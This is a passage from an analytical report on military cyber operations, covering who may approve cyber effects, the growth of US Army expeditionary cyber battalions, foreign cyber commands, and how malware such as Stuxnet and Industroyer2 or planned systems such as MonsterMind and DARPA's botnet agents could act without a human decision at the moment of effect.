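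This would let the agencies have the argument in advance, when they have time for it. It would still be unclear what the intruders were doing, so someone would have to judge which response fitted. Prepared responses also go out of date, so Jensen and Work want officials to reassess them periodically with war games and crisis simulations.

Pre-approval resembles an instruction to a machine because the person who gives it decides about a whole class of cases without seeing any of them. The permission for the radar could be turned into software almost line by line:

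| Part of the permission | For an officer | For software |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Radars of a named model | Equipment that matches a stored description |
| Place and time | Inside the division's area until the operation ends | A list of permitted networks and an expiry date |
| Condition | The radar is tracking friendly aircraft | A data value that indicates tracking |
| Effect | Interrupt the data feed for up to an hour | A fixed routine with a timer |
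| Exception | Nothing that also serves civilians | A check against known civilian connections |

An officer can notice when a case meets the conditions but is not what the approver had in mind. The permission might cover the radar in the refugee camp because nobody thought to mention camps. An officer watching the drone's video could see the tents, wonder what else the radar's generator was powering, and call division. The software would go ahead unless its designers had anticipated the problem. But an officer with ten minutes, a valid permission and only a set of coordinates might well go ahead too.

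## How far has the spread gone?

By late 2026 the US Army had one battalion to take cyber effects into the field and was about to form a second. The Army has worked on this for twelve years, and the people and equipment have arrived, mostly later than planned. Evidence that field commanders are allowed to approve their own cyber effects is much harder to find.

### The pilot and the RAND study

*Historic activation of the U.S. Army's 11th Cyber Battalion* (Stover, 2022) traces the battalion to Cyber Support to Corps and Below, a pilot that General Raymond Odierno, then the Army's chief of staff, began in 2014. In the pilot, cyber specialists joined ordinary brigades on exercises at the Army's training centres. For an exercise in January 2016, the National Training Center in California built a working copy of an internet provider for several mock villages. Role-players used its Wi-Fi to chat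 or to help the opposing force find American soldiers, and the American units could detect this activity and act against it.

Army Cyber Command asked RAND, a research organisation, to develop a strategy for cyber support to tactical units. The resulting report, *Tactical Cyber* (Porche, Paul and colleagues, 2017), found that offensive cyber operations did not yet exist at the tactical level and noted that some people thought they never would. Brigade commanders could take basic measures to defend their own networks, but officials disagreed about what else existing authorities allowed. The RAND team expected higher headquarters to keep control of approvals in the near term.

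They therefore proposed "tethering", in which a soldier with some special training and equipment would go forward with the infantry while experts far from the front did the difficult work over a communications link. They illustrated this with a scene from the 1986 film *Aliens* in which a marine attaches a device to the controls of a locked door and opens it, possibly with help from the mother ship. Cardon, then the head of Army Cyber Command, had suggested that small teams could also use such a link to get permission from national agencies, which would leave the decision in the rear.

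This depends on the link working, and Porche and colleagues themselves describe tactical networks as slow, error-prone and only intermittently connected. If the link fails, a tethered team could lose both its experts and its source of permission in the kind of war in which Bobenrieth and Watts expect commanders to need their own authority. Equipment is also a problem, because the Army and the Air Force had both struggled to keep their defensive teams' portable kits up to date.

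The RAND team use four criteria to decide which operations are practical for a brigade: whether someone has to be near the target, how often the brigade would use the technique, how many experts it takes, and whether the effect will stay within a limited area and time. The jammers that American units used against roadside bombs in Iraq do well on all four, while a long intrusion into a national air-defence network does badly on most.

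The RAND study was more optimistic about authority in the long run, partly because of the Marine Corps' success in signals intelligence. In 2002 the Marines became the first service to get quick access to the NSA's databases from the field. They accepted and followed every condition the agency set, then asked for a little more access. The study also looked at armed drones, whose use had grown faster than the law governing them, and concluded: "If you build it, they [the authorities] will come."

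Neither precedent fits well. The Marines gained access to information, which damaged nothing by itself, and the NSA could withdraw that access if they misused it. Senior officials gave the drone programme its authorisations during a campaign against al-Qaeda, so it is a poor example of a brigade commander gaining the power to decide. But the forecast can be checked, because the Army went on to build the capability.

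### From the 915th to the 11th Cyber Battalion

The US Army activated the 915th Cyber Warfare Battalion in June 2018, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army to stand up second expeditionary cyber battalion in coming months*. A year later it had fewer than forty soldiers. The 11th Cyber Battalion replaced it in October 2022, and by that December had more than 300 people and four expeditionary teams. Each team combines cyber operations, electronic warfare and information work, and joins another unit on request. The Army had set up the 915th as a special-purpose organisation, the kind it closes when the mission ends, whereas the 11th has a standard structure based on doctrine.

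Growth then slowed. In 2022 the Army expected the 11th Cyber Battalion to have twelve teams by September 2027, but in November 2024 it had five. DefenseScoop's *Army building a new expeditionary cyber battalion* (2024) describes a force plan from February 2024 that added 90 posts for two more teams to complete the 11th, and another 390 posts to begin a 12th Cyber Battalion. On those figures, the 11th would stop at seven teams and the remaining growth would be in the 12th.

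In October 2026, more than two and a half years after the Army ordered the new posts, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said the second battalion should begin forming "in earnest within the next couple months". He called it an exact replica of the 11th and expected it to reach initial operating capability within a year.

Most public information about the teams' work concerns training. By late 2024 they had taken part in more than two dozen rotations at the Army's combat training centres. That August, DefenseScoop (2024) reported plans for the battalion to send a full company to an exercise for the first time, in Hawaii, with its soldiers on both sides. Early in 2025, two teams supported an infantry division and a special forces group in the California desert. The U.S. Army's *11th Cyber Battalion “Leviathans”* (2025), an article by one of the battalion's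 officers, reports that teams had carried out offensive cyber operations by radio in such exercises. Exercises are good evidence that soldiers can operate the equipment, but much weaker evidence that it would work on an enemy's network, since the Army builds the targets.

One team went to Europe shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It advised the Army's regional headquarters on electronic warfare, information operations and planning defensive and offensive cyber operations. This was planning support, and the Army has not said that the team caused any effect.

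The Army's descriptions of the 915th's offensive role are hard to reconcile. In 2020 a spokesperson told C4ISRNET that the battalion was the Army's only formation able to conduct offensive cyber operations in support of its forces in the field. Two years later, one of the battalion's company commanders recalled watching it acquire vehicles and weapons "while inching closer and closer" to offensive operations. Both accounts could be accurate if the battalion had the people and equipment but seldom or never had permission and a target.

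The best evidence of local control is a real operation in which a field commander directed cyber effects. In October 2026, Eubank said that the 11th was working for Joint Task Force–Southern Border, the military mission on the US border with Mexico, and was providing cyber effects by radio "as directed by the division commander".

The border mission is still a limited case. Ceder gives no details of the targets or the effects, and the division commander may be acting under a standing permission that covers only certain effects. The effects also travelled by radio, and tactical commanders had more freedom to use effects of that kind as early as 2020. The mission shows that a division can have a cyber team at its disposal, but not whether the division could have approved an intrusion through a distant network.

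Divisions are also still learning how to use these teams. Captain Sean Thorpe, who was responsible for cyber and electromagnetic activities in the 10th Mountain Division, told DefenseScoop in 2024 that there was "a lot of question" about how the battalion would support a division. He valued the battalion because it could gain access to enemy equipment that is always high on a division's target list.

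A cyber team near the front may not work for the unit beside it. The U.S. Army's *Army principal cyber advisor commends ARCYBER innovations* describes five-person "expeditionary firing crews" that the battalion demonstrated in July 2025. The crews were meant to deliver strategic cyber effects for theatre-level objectives, so a nearby brigade commander might have little say in what they did.

### How a nearby team reaches a closed network

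Closed military networks often include radio links because vehicles, sensors and command posts must exchange data while moving. A nearby team that understands the signal may be able to send its own.

The team must first listen to work out which transmitters belong to the enemy, what they are for, and whether the radio link leads to other machines or only to a single vehicle. It can then jam the link by drowning out the signal. In a radio-enabled cyber operation, the team instead sends a signal that the receiving equipment accepts as data. This affects the equipment behind the antenna and may also affect other machines on the same network.

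Radio signals weaken with distance, and hills and buildings block them, so someone has to bring an antenna close enough, on foot, in a vehicle or on a drone. In 2020 the Army was developing a device that could jam signals and deliver cyber effects by radio from its large Gray Eagle drones.

The soldiers who bring the antenna can hold the link open while operators elsewhere use it to enter the closed network. Lieutenant General Kevin Kennedy, as commander of Air Forces Cyber, said he thought of expeditionary forces primarily as people whose physical position could help his command create its effects. This arrangement spreads people and antennas but leaves the skilled operators, and probably the decision-making, at the centre.

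A team that gets close may still fail to get in, because the link may be encrypted or the equipment may reject any device it does not recognise. The team's own transmissions can also give away its position. Porche and colleagues point out that two forces within radio line of sight of each other are both vulnerable.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognised expeditionary cyberspace operations in a revised edition of their cyberspace manual in December 2022. The edition is unclassified, but only people with Pentagon access cards can read it. According to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023), which draws on a copy of the manual, the Joint Chiefs define them as operations that "require the deployment of cyberspace forces within the physical domains". They call these operations key to reaching closed networks and say they often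 have a regional or tactical focus.

This gave expeditionary operations a place in doctrine without putting field commanders in charge of them. The units can come from the Cyber Mission Force or from special operations forces. The services still have to coordinate their capabilities centrally, and planners should consult the intelligence agencies about intelligence gain and loss. A brigade might therefore see more cyber operators in its area without controlling them.

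The line between cyber operations and electronic warfare was still unsettled at that point. Major General Paul Stanton, who ran the Army's cyber school and doctrine centre, expected to begin a 90-day study of it. The distinction matters because the two have different approval rules.

### Task forces, Marines and ships

The Army is also building multi-domain task forces, which combine long-range weapons with cyber, space and electronic warfare. The Army describes them as "theater-level maneuver elements" (Congressional Research Service, *The Army's Multi-Domain Task Force*, 2026), so they serve a regional commander more than a brigade. In October 2026 the Army activated the 4th Multi-Domain Task Force for the Indo-Pacific. It has four battalions and should grow to 2,100 soldiers, according to Wentling's *US Army activates new multi-domain task force to 'deny, disrupt' enemies* (2026).

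The size of a task force is a poor guide to its offensive cyber capability. In 2020 the Army said that the cyber detachment in its first task force had neither the personnel nor the infrastructure for offensive operations. The detachment would mostly defend tactical networks, and sometimes those of a host country.

By 2026 these formations were working on closer integration. In April the 2nd Multi-Domain Task Force took part in Arcane Thunder, an exercise in Germany, Poland and the United States. *Arcane Thunder 26 Press Release*, from the US military's media service DVIDS, says the exercise would qualify company-sized teams combining cyber, space, electronic warfare and conventional forces. But the U.S. Army's *Army pushes the boundaries of next-gen warfare* quotes a participant who said synchronising with the manoeuvre force (the infantry and armour that do most of the ground fighting)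 was still "the next step".

The Marine Corps created information groups in 2017 to support its largest field formations, the Marine expeditionary forces. The groups combine electronic warfare, intelligence, communications, space and cyber. From about 2021 the Marines also sent small cyber elements to sea with their expeditionary units. Major General Joseph Matos, deputy commander of the Marines' cyber component, said in 2023 that the aim was "to extend Cyber Command out to those forward units".

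Matos also said that an infantry battalion that wanted a cyber effect would no longer have to work out for itself how to reach a combatant command, because the new Marine Corps Information Command would know whom to call at Cyber Command or the NSA. This would address part of the complaint that cyber support is too laborious to request. The arrangement resembles RAND's tether, in that units would gain better access to the centre but not the power to approve effects.

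The Navy was less advanced. In 2023 it was building "non-kinetic effects teams" to reinforce forces afloat. Chris Cleary, the Navy department's principal cyber adviser, spoke of "eventually potentially offensive cyber being delivered from sea". It is not publicly clear whether any Marine or Navy formation had gained its own approval authority by 2026.

The table separates what the US forces had in place from what they were still planning or had not made clear.

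| Development | In place | Planned or unclear in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 11th Cyber Battalion | More than 300 people by 2022, a sixth team by early 2025, a mission on the southern border | Which effects a division commander may approve |
| Second expeditionary battalion | 390 posts from the 2024 force plan | Forming the unit, then initial capability within a year |
| Multi-domain task forces | A 4th task force, activated in October 2026 | Its growth to 2,100 soldiers, and any offensive cyber role |
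| Marine information groups | Groups since 2017, small cyber elements at sea by 2023 | Any approval authority of their own |
| Joint doctrine | A definition of expeditionary operations since December 2022 | Any general transfer of approval to tactical commanders |

The middle column shows a real change since 2014, when the Army had only a pilot, but a small one for an army of several hundred thousand soldiers. Even seven teams would be too few for every division to have its own if the teams also had to train, rest and support special operations forces. The U.S. Army's *Secretary of the Army sees future of cyber warfare, AI integration* reports that in March 2026 Eubank described his command's role as giving "commanders at every echelon" a full spectrum of capabilities. This is still mostly an aspiration for brigades and battalions.

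### Cybercom 2.0 and the campaign for a Cyber Force

In November 2025 the Pentagon released a new plan, widely known as Cybercom 2.0, for recruiting, training and keeping cyber personnel. The services still supply the people, but Cyber Command gets more influence over whom they choose, how those people train and where they go next.

The plan creates an organisation to manage talent, a centre for advanced training and another for developing new tools and tactics. In *Written Testimony of the Honorable Katherine E. Sutton*, Sutton (2026) told senators that she would oversee 97 tasks divided among 17 parts of the department.

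Much of this is years away. The Record's *Don't call it Cyber Command 2.0* reports that the training centre would be minimally ready late in fiscal 2028 and fully operational in fiscal 2031. The innovation centre would take on its duties between fiscal 2026 and some time after fiscal 2030. The services would phase in "fully functional tactical level" support until fiscal 2032 and 2033. "Tactical" here refers to what the services provide to Cyber Command, so those dates don't show when infantry brigades will have cyber tools.

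The plan could still help field units by sending them experienced operators. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, wants operators to serve extended tours in the Cyber Mission Force and then move to a tactical cyber unit in their own service. Edwards's Marines had followed a similar path. But operators who stay longer at Fort Meade are unavailable to the 11th Cyber Battalion during that time, and the second battalion will be recruiting in the same years.

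The plan to make conditions uniform includes standard incentive pay for people who do the same work in different services. Days before the new scheme was due to begin in October 2026, as troops and service leaders prepared for pay cuts, the Pentagon let the services keep their old schemes for another year. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*, reports that experts feared the cuts would damage morale.

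Supporters of a separate Cyber Force think that Cybercom 2.0 does not fix the main problem. Lonergan and Montgomery (2026) argue in *Implementing Cybercom 2.0 Should Not Postpone Establishing a Cyber Force* that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps have never made cyber personnel a priority, and that the plan gives Cyber Command few ways to make them do so. They quote a congressman who counted about thirteen generals and admirals at the command, only one of whom had a cyber background. Lonergan sits on one of the commissions working on a Cyber Force, so she is an advocate as well as an analyst.

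The main argument against building a new service is that it would take too long. General Timothy Haugh, a former head of Cyber Command, wanted to begin with the steps that cost least and bring the quickest return. Another former official warned against stopping for "a couple of years" to build a new service when China might be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. Lonergan and Montgomery reply that Cybercom 2.0 will also miss that date, since its training centre opens in 2028 at the earliest. They add that Admiral Mike Rogers, another former head of the command, asked for more time nearly a decade ago, and the problems were still there after the delay.

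The argument about delays is persuasive, but the argument for a separate Cyber Force as the alternative is less so. *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a think-tank plan from June 2026 estimated the service would need $10 billion and at least a year to set up. Training experienced operators would take much longer.

Congress has not settled whether to create a Cyber Force. Novelly (2026), in *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues*, reports that lawmakers rejected the Cyber Force amendment in committee but advanced other provisions to examine Cyber Command's role and resources. Sutton says that the country does not have to choose between Cybercom 2.0 and a Cyber Force, and that Cybercom 2.0 would work with a Cyber Force or under the current structure.

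Either reform would centralise careers and training, but operators could still work in the field. A Cyber Force could attach teams to brigades, as the Air Force does with its joint terminal attack controllers. The brigade would then have cyber support from people whose promotions, equipment and possibly permissions came from another service.

### Did authority move down in Venezuela or Iran?

The operations of 2026 are the obvious place to look for a change in practice, because cyber effects accompanied combat. In his April testimony, Rudd confirmed that cyber effects were part of Southern Command's mission in Venezuela, praising Cyber Command's people for "pivoting to integrate cyber effects and intelligence" with it.

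But Rudd describes a central organisation supporting a regional one. Southern Command had the mission, and Cyber Command supplied the cyber effects. He does not mention any field commander receiving authority to approve them. He writes that because he leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, "I can make and execute decisions at the speed of war". If authority has moved in recent years, this suggests that it has moved from the White House and the defence secretary to a four-star general at Fort Meade.

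His account of Iran is even less informative. He says that Cyber Command helped Central Command strengthen the cyber defences of Israel and other regional partners, and gave policymakers information and options. General Caine's remark about disrupted Iranian communications and sensors is better evidence of offensive effects in that campaign, but Caine did not say who had approved them.

Rudd's testimony does not rule out a new chain of approval. He writes that the national cyber strategy of March 2026 "affords additional operational latitude" for cyber operations, but he does not say who has that latitude or what they may do with it. He would be unlikely to reveal a new chain of approval in an unclassified statement to a committee, so his silence is only weak evidence that none exists.

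Neither campaign was a strong test of the argument for delegation. The United States chose when to begin, had time to prepare access, and could expect its headquarters to stay in contact with one another. Central control works best under those conditions, so the success of the raid on Caracas is weak evidence of how well it would work in a war where headquarters are scattered and cut off.

### Cyber commands in other states

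The broadest data on other countries come from *The Global Spread of Cyber Forces, 2000–2018* (2021), by the political scientist Jason Blessing. He looked for active-duty military organisations with the capability and authority to direct cyber operations for strategic purposes, and found that they had spread widely over the period. He classified them by how high they stood in the chain of command and by whether they belonged to an existing branch, formed a service of their own or drew on several services.

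Blessing's data cannot show whether cyber tools have reached field units, because he counts a state once it creates an organisation for strategic cyber operations, even if that organisation never helps a brigade. A new national command may also take over work that separate services did before, so cyber forces can spread from country to country while control within each country becomes more centralised.

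In 2020 Britain announced the National Cyber Force, which brings military personnel together with staff from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and from the foreign intelligence service. In 2025 the government decided to add a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to lead military cyber defence and coordinate offensive work with the National Cyber Force. The new command could make it easier for a British field commander to find the right people, but offensive operations would still depend on a national organisation that the armed forces share with the intelligence agencies.

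France has said more about using cyber effects in battle. It set up a cyber command in 2017, and in 2019 its defence ministry published parts of a doctrine for offensive operations. French forces may use cyber effects alone or with conventional weapons, including to support tactical operations. But the president and the chief of the defence staff remain in charge, and the cyber command plans and coordinates the operations, so tactical commanders have no general power to approve them.

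A country can appear in a count of cyber forces for years before its force has much freedom to act. The Dutch Defence Cyber Command, for example, dates from 2014, but in peacetime Dutch law gives the power to enter foreign networks to the intelligence services, not the command. Military operators who want to prepare for a future conflict therefore depend on those services for access.

China has reorganised its cyber forces twice in a decade, both times at the national level. It put cyber, space and electronic warfare units into a Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015. In April 2024 it dissolved that force and created a separate Cyberspace Force under the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party controls the armed forces. Chinese military writers have long discussed combining network attacks with other weapons, so Edwards may be right about their intentions.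 Public evidence about what an ordinary Chinese brigade can do is too limited to confirm this.

Israel considered a unified cyber command in 2015 and dropped the idea two years later. Offensive work stayed with Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, and defence stayed with the military's communications branch. The Israeli military publishes little about how its cyber specialists support units in the field, so the lack of a single command does not show that local commanders have more authority.

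Russia is a clearer case of specialists helping ordinary troops. In 2024 the security company Mandiant reported that Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, had provided infrastructure that front-line forces probably used to extract Signal and Telegram messages from captured phones. In 2023 Ukraine's security service said that the same group had tried to enter Ukrainian military systems through tablets captured on the battlefield. In both cases soldiers supplied physical access that the specialists could not get from a distance, much as an American expeditionary team would. Both operations were espionage, however, and neither report shows a Russian battalion commander ordering a cyber effect.

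In Ukraine, offensive cyber work spread more visibly to civilians than down to brigades. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the government called on volunteers to join an "IT Army", which flooded Russian websites with traffic, while the military and civilian intelligence services ran their own operations. Although Ukraine had plenty of people willing to attack Russian networks, its legislators still wanted a central military organisation to direct such work. In October 2025, parliament approved at first reading a bill to create a Cyber Force within the armed forces.

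## Can a cyber effect be triggered when no person acts?

Yes, software can start a cyber effect at a set time, when something happens inside the target, or when the software identifies a particular machine or detects an incoming attack. It can also work towards a goal through steps that nobody chose.

In each case a person decided something beforehand. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army, Haataja (2024) describes autonomy as "a form of control as opposed to an absence of control". People exercise that control before they activate the software. How much control they keep depends on how long before the effect they made their last decision and how precisely that decision fixed the target.

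### A set time

With a timer, a person chooses the target, the effect and the moment, and the software only checks a clock.

The Russian group Sandworm built timers into two attacks on Ukraine's power grid. *Industroyer* (2017), an analysis by the Slovak security company ESET, found malware set to activate on 17 December 2016, the day of a power cut in Ukraine. ESET thought it "highly probable" that the attackers had used this malware. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, by the industrial security company Dragos, confirmed that they had used it against a transmission substation in Kyiv. The date in the code shows that the effect could start by itself, though the attackers may still have been watching that night.

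The timeline of the 2022 attack is clearer. ESET (2022) dated the new version, Industroyer2, to 23 March and found that the attackers had scheduled it to run at 16:10 UTC on 8 April. The attackers aimed it at eight high-voltage substations, according to the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme on industrial system security. Vumetric's *Sandworm hackers fail to take down Ukrainian energy provider* (2022) reports that they created the scheduled task at 15:02. If that was on the same day, the last known human act came about 68 minutes before the planned blackout.

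During the 68-minute delay, the attackers could have cancelled the task if they still had access, and anyone who found it on the energy company's computers could have deleted it. Otherwise, the timer would have gone off even if the two governments had signed a ceasefire at 15:30. MITRE's *Industroyer2* (2023) records that defenders discovered the malware in time and that it had no impact.

### A condition inside the target

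Some effects are useful only at a moment nobody can predict, such as when a radar begins to track an aircraft. For these, a person decides in advance what event the software should look for and what it should do, and the software acts when it detects that event.

Stuxnet, the worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, worked this way. Its two main versions both tried to break the plant's centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs both versions from the code and from what was known about the plant.

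The earlier version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It started only under a combination of conditions that might occur very rarely. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the control room would see nothing unusual. Its makers also programmed it to monitor the centrifuges during the attack, so it could stop before a simultaneous failure gave the operation away.

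The later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuge motors. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, a 2011 analysis by the antivirus company Symantec, describes the trigger for this change. The code counted readings that showed the motors running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, up to 60 readings a minute. The counter started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104. At the maximum rate, those 1,111,968 readings took just under thirteen days.

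Two hours later, the code sped the motors up to 1,410 hertz, about a third above their normal speed, for fifteen minutes. It then let the plant run normally and started a new count, this time from zero, that took about 27 days. In the next attack it slowed the motors almost to a stop and sped them up again. When one controller reached the required count, the others linked to the same Windows system began their attacks too, and none of these steps needed a signal from outside.

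### Recognition of a particular machine

Before Stuxnet counted anything, it checked whether it had reached the right equipment. According to Symantec, the later version looked for a particular model of Siemens controller, a particular communications module and at least 33 motor drives from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. If it did not find them, it left the controller alone.

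This check mattered because the worm copied itself widely. By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Langner thinks contractors carried it from Natanz to their other clients, whose own contractors then carried it further. On computers with no connection to the right equipment, the sabotage code did nothing, although the owners still had to remove the worm.

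Even so, the stored description identified a type of installation, not an address. Langner points out that the self-copying version might have reached secret Iranian nuclear sites unknown to the attackers. If one of those sites had used the same equipment, the software could have attacked a building that no person had selected. The attackers might have welcomed that, but they could not have checked first what else was in the building.

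Software can also recognise a person. Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, describe DeepLocker, a demonstration by IBM's research division. It kept its harmful code encrypted until a neural network confirmed the target, for example by recognising a face through a webcam or a voice through a microphone. Unlike a check for whether a controller has 33 drives of the right make, face recognition is a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide in advance how close a match is close enough.

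### Could anyone have stopped Stuxnet?

Langner argues that the attackers "simply lacked the technical capability to call the attack off". They could communicate with some infected office computers through servers on the internet, and could have stopped sending new attack routines. But the malware could not remove its code from a controller it had already infected. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers, and the attackers lost what online control they had.

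Symantec lists an uninstall routine among Stuxnet's functions. This is compatible with Langner's account, because removing the worm from a Windows computer would not have cleaned the plant's controllers. Later versions were set to stop spreading in June 2012, but that did not protect equipment already under attack. The engineers at Natanz were best placed to stop the attack, and could have reloaded clean software if they had known what was wrong.

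The evidence for how Stuxnet worked is strong because independent analysts have examined copies of the code. The evidence for what it achieved is much weaker. Langner calls the outcome unclear, since nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* says only that the loss of so many centrifuges in a short time "could have resulted" from it. The centrifuges were also an old design that often broke without sabotage.

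The attribution to the United States and Israel also rests on press reporting. Langner notes that several senior officials talked to a New York Times journalist about the operation, which makes the attribution credible but is not an official admission by a government.

### Automatic defence and automatic counterattack

A timer or a stored description triggers an effect that somebody planned against a chosen target. In an automatic response, the other side's behaviour triggers the effect, and the defender may not know in advance who the other side will be.

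A firewall is an ordinary example of a cyber effect triggered when no person acts. It blocks traffic that meets criteria set by an administrator. Other tools detect malicious activity, stop it and sometimes repair the damage. Haataja finds that international law does not prevent a state from using such tools on its own networks. The tools make mistakes, and a rule that is too strict may lock out a hospital's own doctors. But these mistakes mainly affect the network's owner, who agreed to the rule and can switch it off.

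DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested how much more of this work machines could do. In its Cyber Grand Challenge, more than 100 teams competed to build systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven systems met in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, they examined software that nobody had analysed before, repaired flaws within seconds instead of the usual months, and searched for weaknesses in their opponents' systems. A team's score depended partly on keeping its software working, so a repair that blocked an attack but broke the program could lower its score.

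The winner was Mayhem, built by a company called ForAllSecure. The organisers of a hacking contest for human experts then invited it to compete, and Mike Walker, who ran the programme, said he did not expect it to finish well (DARPA, 2016). In another statement, Walker called the final "clear proof of principle" for defence at machine speed (DARPA, 2016). That is a fair description of a contest held on an isolated, purpose-built network, where every opponent had agreed to take part. The contest showed that one system could find flaws both to repair them and to exploit them, so the same technology could be used for defence or attack. It did not show that a machine could safely attack an opponent that had not agreed to take part.

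Edward Snowden told Wired magazine in 2014 that the NSA was working on a programme called MonsterMind. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, a news agency report on the Wired article, the software would look for patterns of internet traffic that indicated a foreign attack and could counterattack without human involvement. People would have decided beforehand what counted as an attack and how to respond, but the software would have selected the target, which would be the computer the attack seemed to come from.

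Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". A firewall that made the same mistake would only block some traffic from the hospital.

The evidence for MonsterMind is thin. The Christian Science Monitor attributes the account to interviews with Snowden and says that Wired described the programme as "in the works". SecurityWeek attributes it to a leaked document and says that Wired had reviewed some of the leaked files. The NSA declined to comment on the specifics. The allegation that the agency was developing an automatic counterattack is credible, but there is no public evidence that it finished the system, switched it on or used it against anyone. These reports also do not explain whether a supervisor could have stopped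 a response once it began.

A defender can block traffic knowing only that it is unwelcome, but to strike back, the defender also needs to know who sent it, who owns the computer it came from and what else depends on that computer. Haataja argues that an automatic system could strike back lawfully only if it could make complex legal and factual assessments of this kind. Even a team of analysts would struggle to establish the facts quickly, and the point of automating a counterattack is to act before such a team could finish.

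### Software that chooses its own steps

Stuxnet's makers programmed in advance everything it would do to the centrifuges. Other software receives a goal and some limits, and works out the steps itself.

In 2017 DARPA planned a programme of this kind against botnets, which are large groups of hijacked devices that an attacker controls together. A botnet may include home routers, office computers and cameras in dozens of countries, and most of their owners don't know the devices are infected. DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems* explains that existing methods were too slow to clean up so many devices. DARPA wanted software agents that could enter the affected networks through known flaws, find the infected devices and neutralise the malware. To work at that scale, the agents had to be effective even if the owners did not know about the infection and took no part.

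*Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (Keromytis, 2017), a presentation to potential bidders, described a software agent that would find its own way through a network it knew only in part. People would write "rules of operation" that limited where the agent could go, set the conditions under which it had to stop, and covered whether and how it could act in critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The agent could remain in a network only for a limited time.

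The programme's targets grew more demanding over three phases of sixteen months each:

| | End of the first phase | End of the third phase |
|---|---|---|
| Share of internet addresses covered | 5 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Accuracy in finding botnets and identifying networks | 80 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Simulated networks in which agents must succeed | 10 | 10,000 |
| Share of the agent's code proved correct | 30 per cent | 95 per cent |

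These figures are goals, not results, and even the final ones leave room for many mistakes. If 95 per cent accuracy means that the software judges 95 networks in 100 correctly, it would misjudge about 50,000 in every million. Some mistakes would be missed infections, which would leave the owner no worse off. Others would lead an agent into a network that had no botnet.

Even a proof that an agent's code follows its rules would not establish that those rules suit a clinic whose heart monitors share a network with an infected camera. Keromytis told bidders that they should keep side effects minimal and would have to understand and measure any they could not avoid.

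The agents had a defensive purpose, but they would have changed devices belonging to people outside the conflict, so in practice they were much closer to a counterattack than to a firewall. DARPA did not settle who could lawfully release them. Keromytis said that the technology would go to "operational partners with the appropriate legal authorities" and that doctrine and legal questions were outside the programme's technical scope. DARPA now lists the programme as complete but does not report whether anyone has used the agents outside a test. The next section covers the AI agents that armed forces are now trying out, which can choose many more of their own steps.

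### Delay and precision

The table compares how long before the effect the last human decision came in each case, and how precisely people had specified the target. The entries for MonsterMind and the botnet agents describe plans rather than known operations.

| Case | Time from last human decision to effect | How people fixed the target | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industroyer2 | About 68 minutes | They chose eight substations | The attackers, while they had access, and the defenders, who did |
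| Stuxnet, later version | At least thirteen days | They described the equipment in detail | Engineers at the plant, but not the attackers |
| Firewall | Often months | They set criteria for traffic, but only on their own network | The network's administrators |
| MonsterMind | Unknown, possibly months | They left it open to any apparent attacker | Unknown |
| DARPA's botnet agents | Unknown | They left it open to any infected device within the rules | Preset stopping conditions, and possibly an operator |

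The facts may change during a long delay, but if the software's description of its target is precise enough, outdated information tends to make the attack fail rather than hit somebody else. At Natanz, Iran altered the number of centrifuges in each group, and Langner writes that changes like this would have made the earlier version of Stuxnet useless. The software would then most likely have done nothing, though he adds that it might have crashed and revealed its presence.

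Suppose an officer releases a botnet agent at noon to clean up every infected device in a region, and five minutes later it disables a router in a clinic. The officer's information is still current, but the officer has never heard of the clinic. A shorter delay would not have helped, because nobody ever looked at that target. NotPetya, covered in a later section, shows how much damage software can do when it spreads to victims that no one picked.

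An automatic counterattack can hit a target that no one specified in advance, long after the last human decision. That decision may have been to switch the system on, perhaps half a year earlier and under a different government. Once an attack occurs, the system responds within moments, which leaves a supervisor almost no time to step in.

When an attack is precisely targeted, someone has chosen the machine, but the choice may still be unlawful and the harm may spread beyond that machine. Sandworm's operators knew exactly which substations they wanted to switch off, and those substations supplied electricity to ordinary people.

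### Has a state used a fully autonomous offensive capability?

The answer depends on how much the software has to do by itself. If it only has to run without real-time human control, Stuxnet qualifies, and Haataja uses it as his example of an offensive autonomous capability. Its use is usually attributed to two states.

"Fully autonomous" normally suggests software that selects its own target, finds a way in and decides whether to cause damage. No state is publicly known to have used offensive software that does all of this. People chose Natanz and the Ukrainian substations as targets, and there is no public evidence that anyone put MonsterMind or DARPA's botnet agents into operation. Wilson and Donnelly likewise write in a 2026 conference paper that fully autonomous warfare between AI systems "is not a current capability". However, they rely heavily on secondary sources, and a war between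 two AI systems is harder to achieve than a single attack by one.

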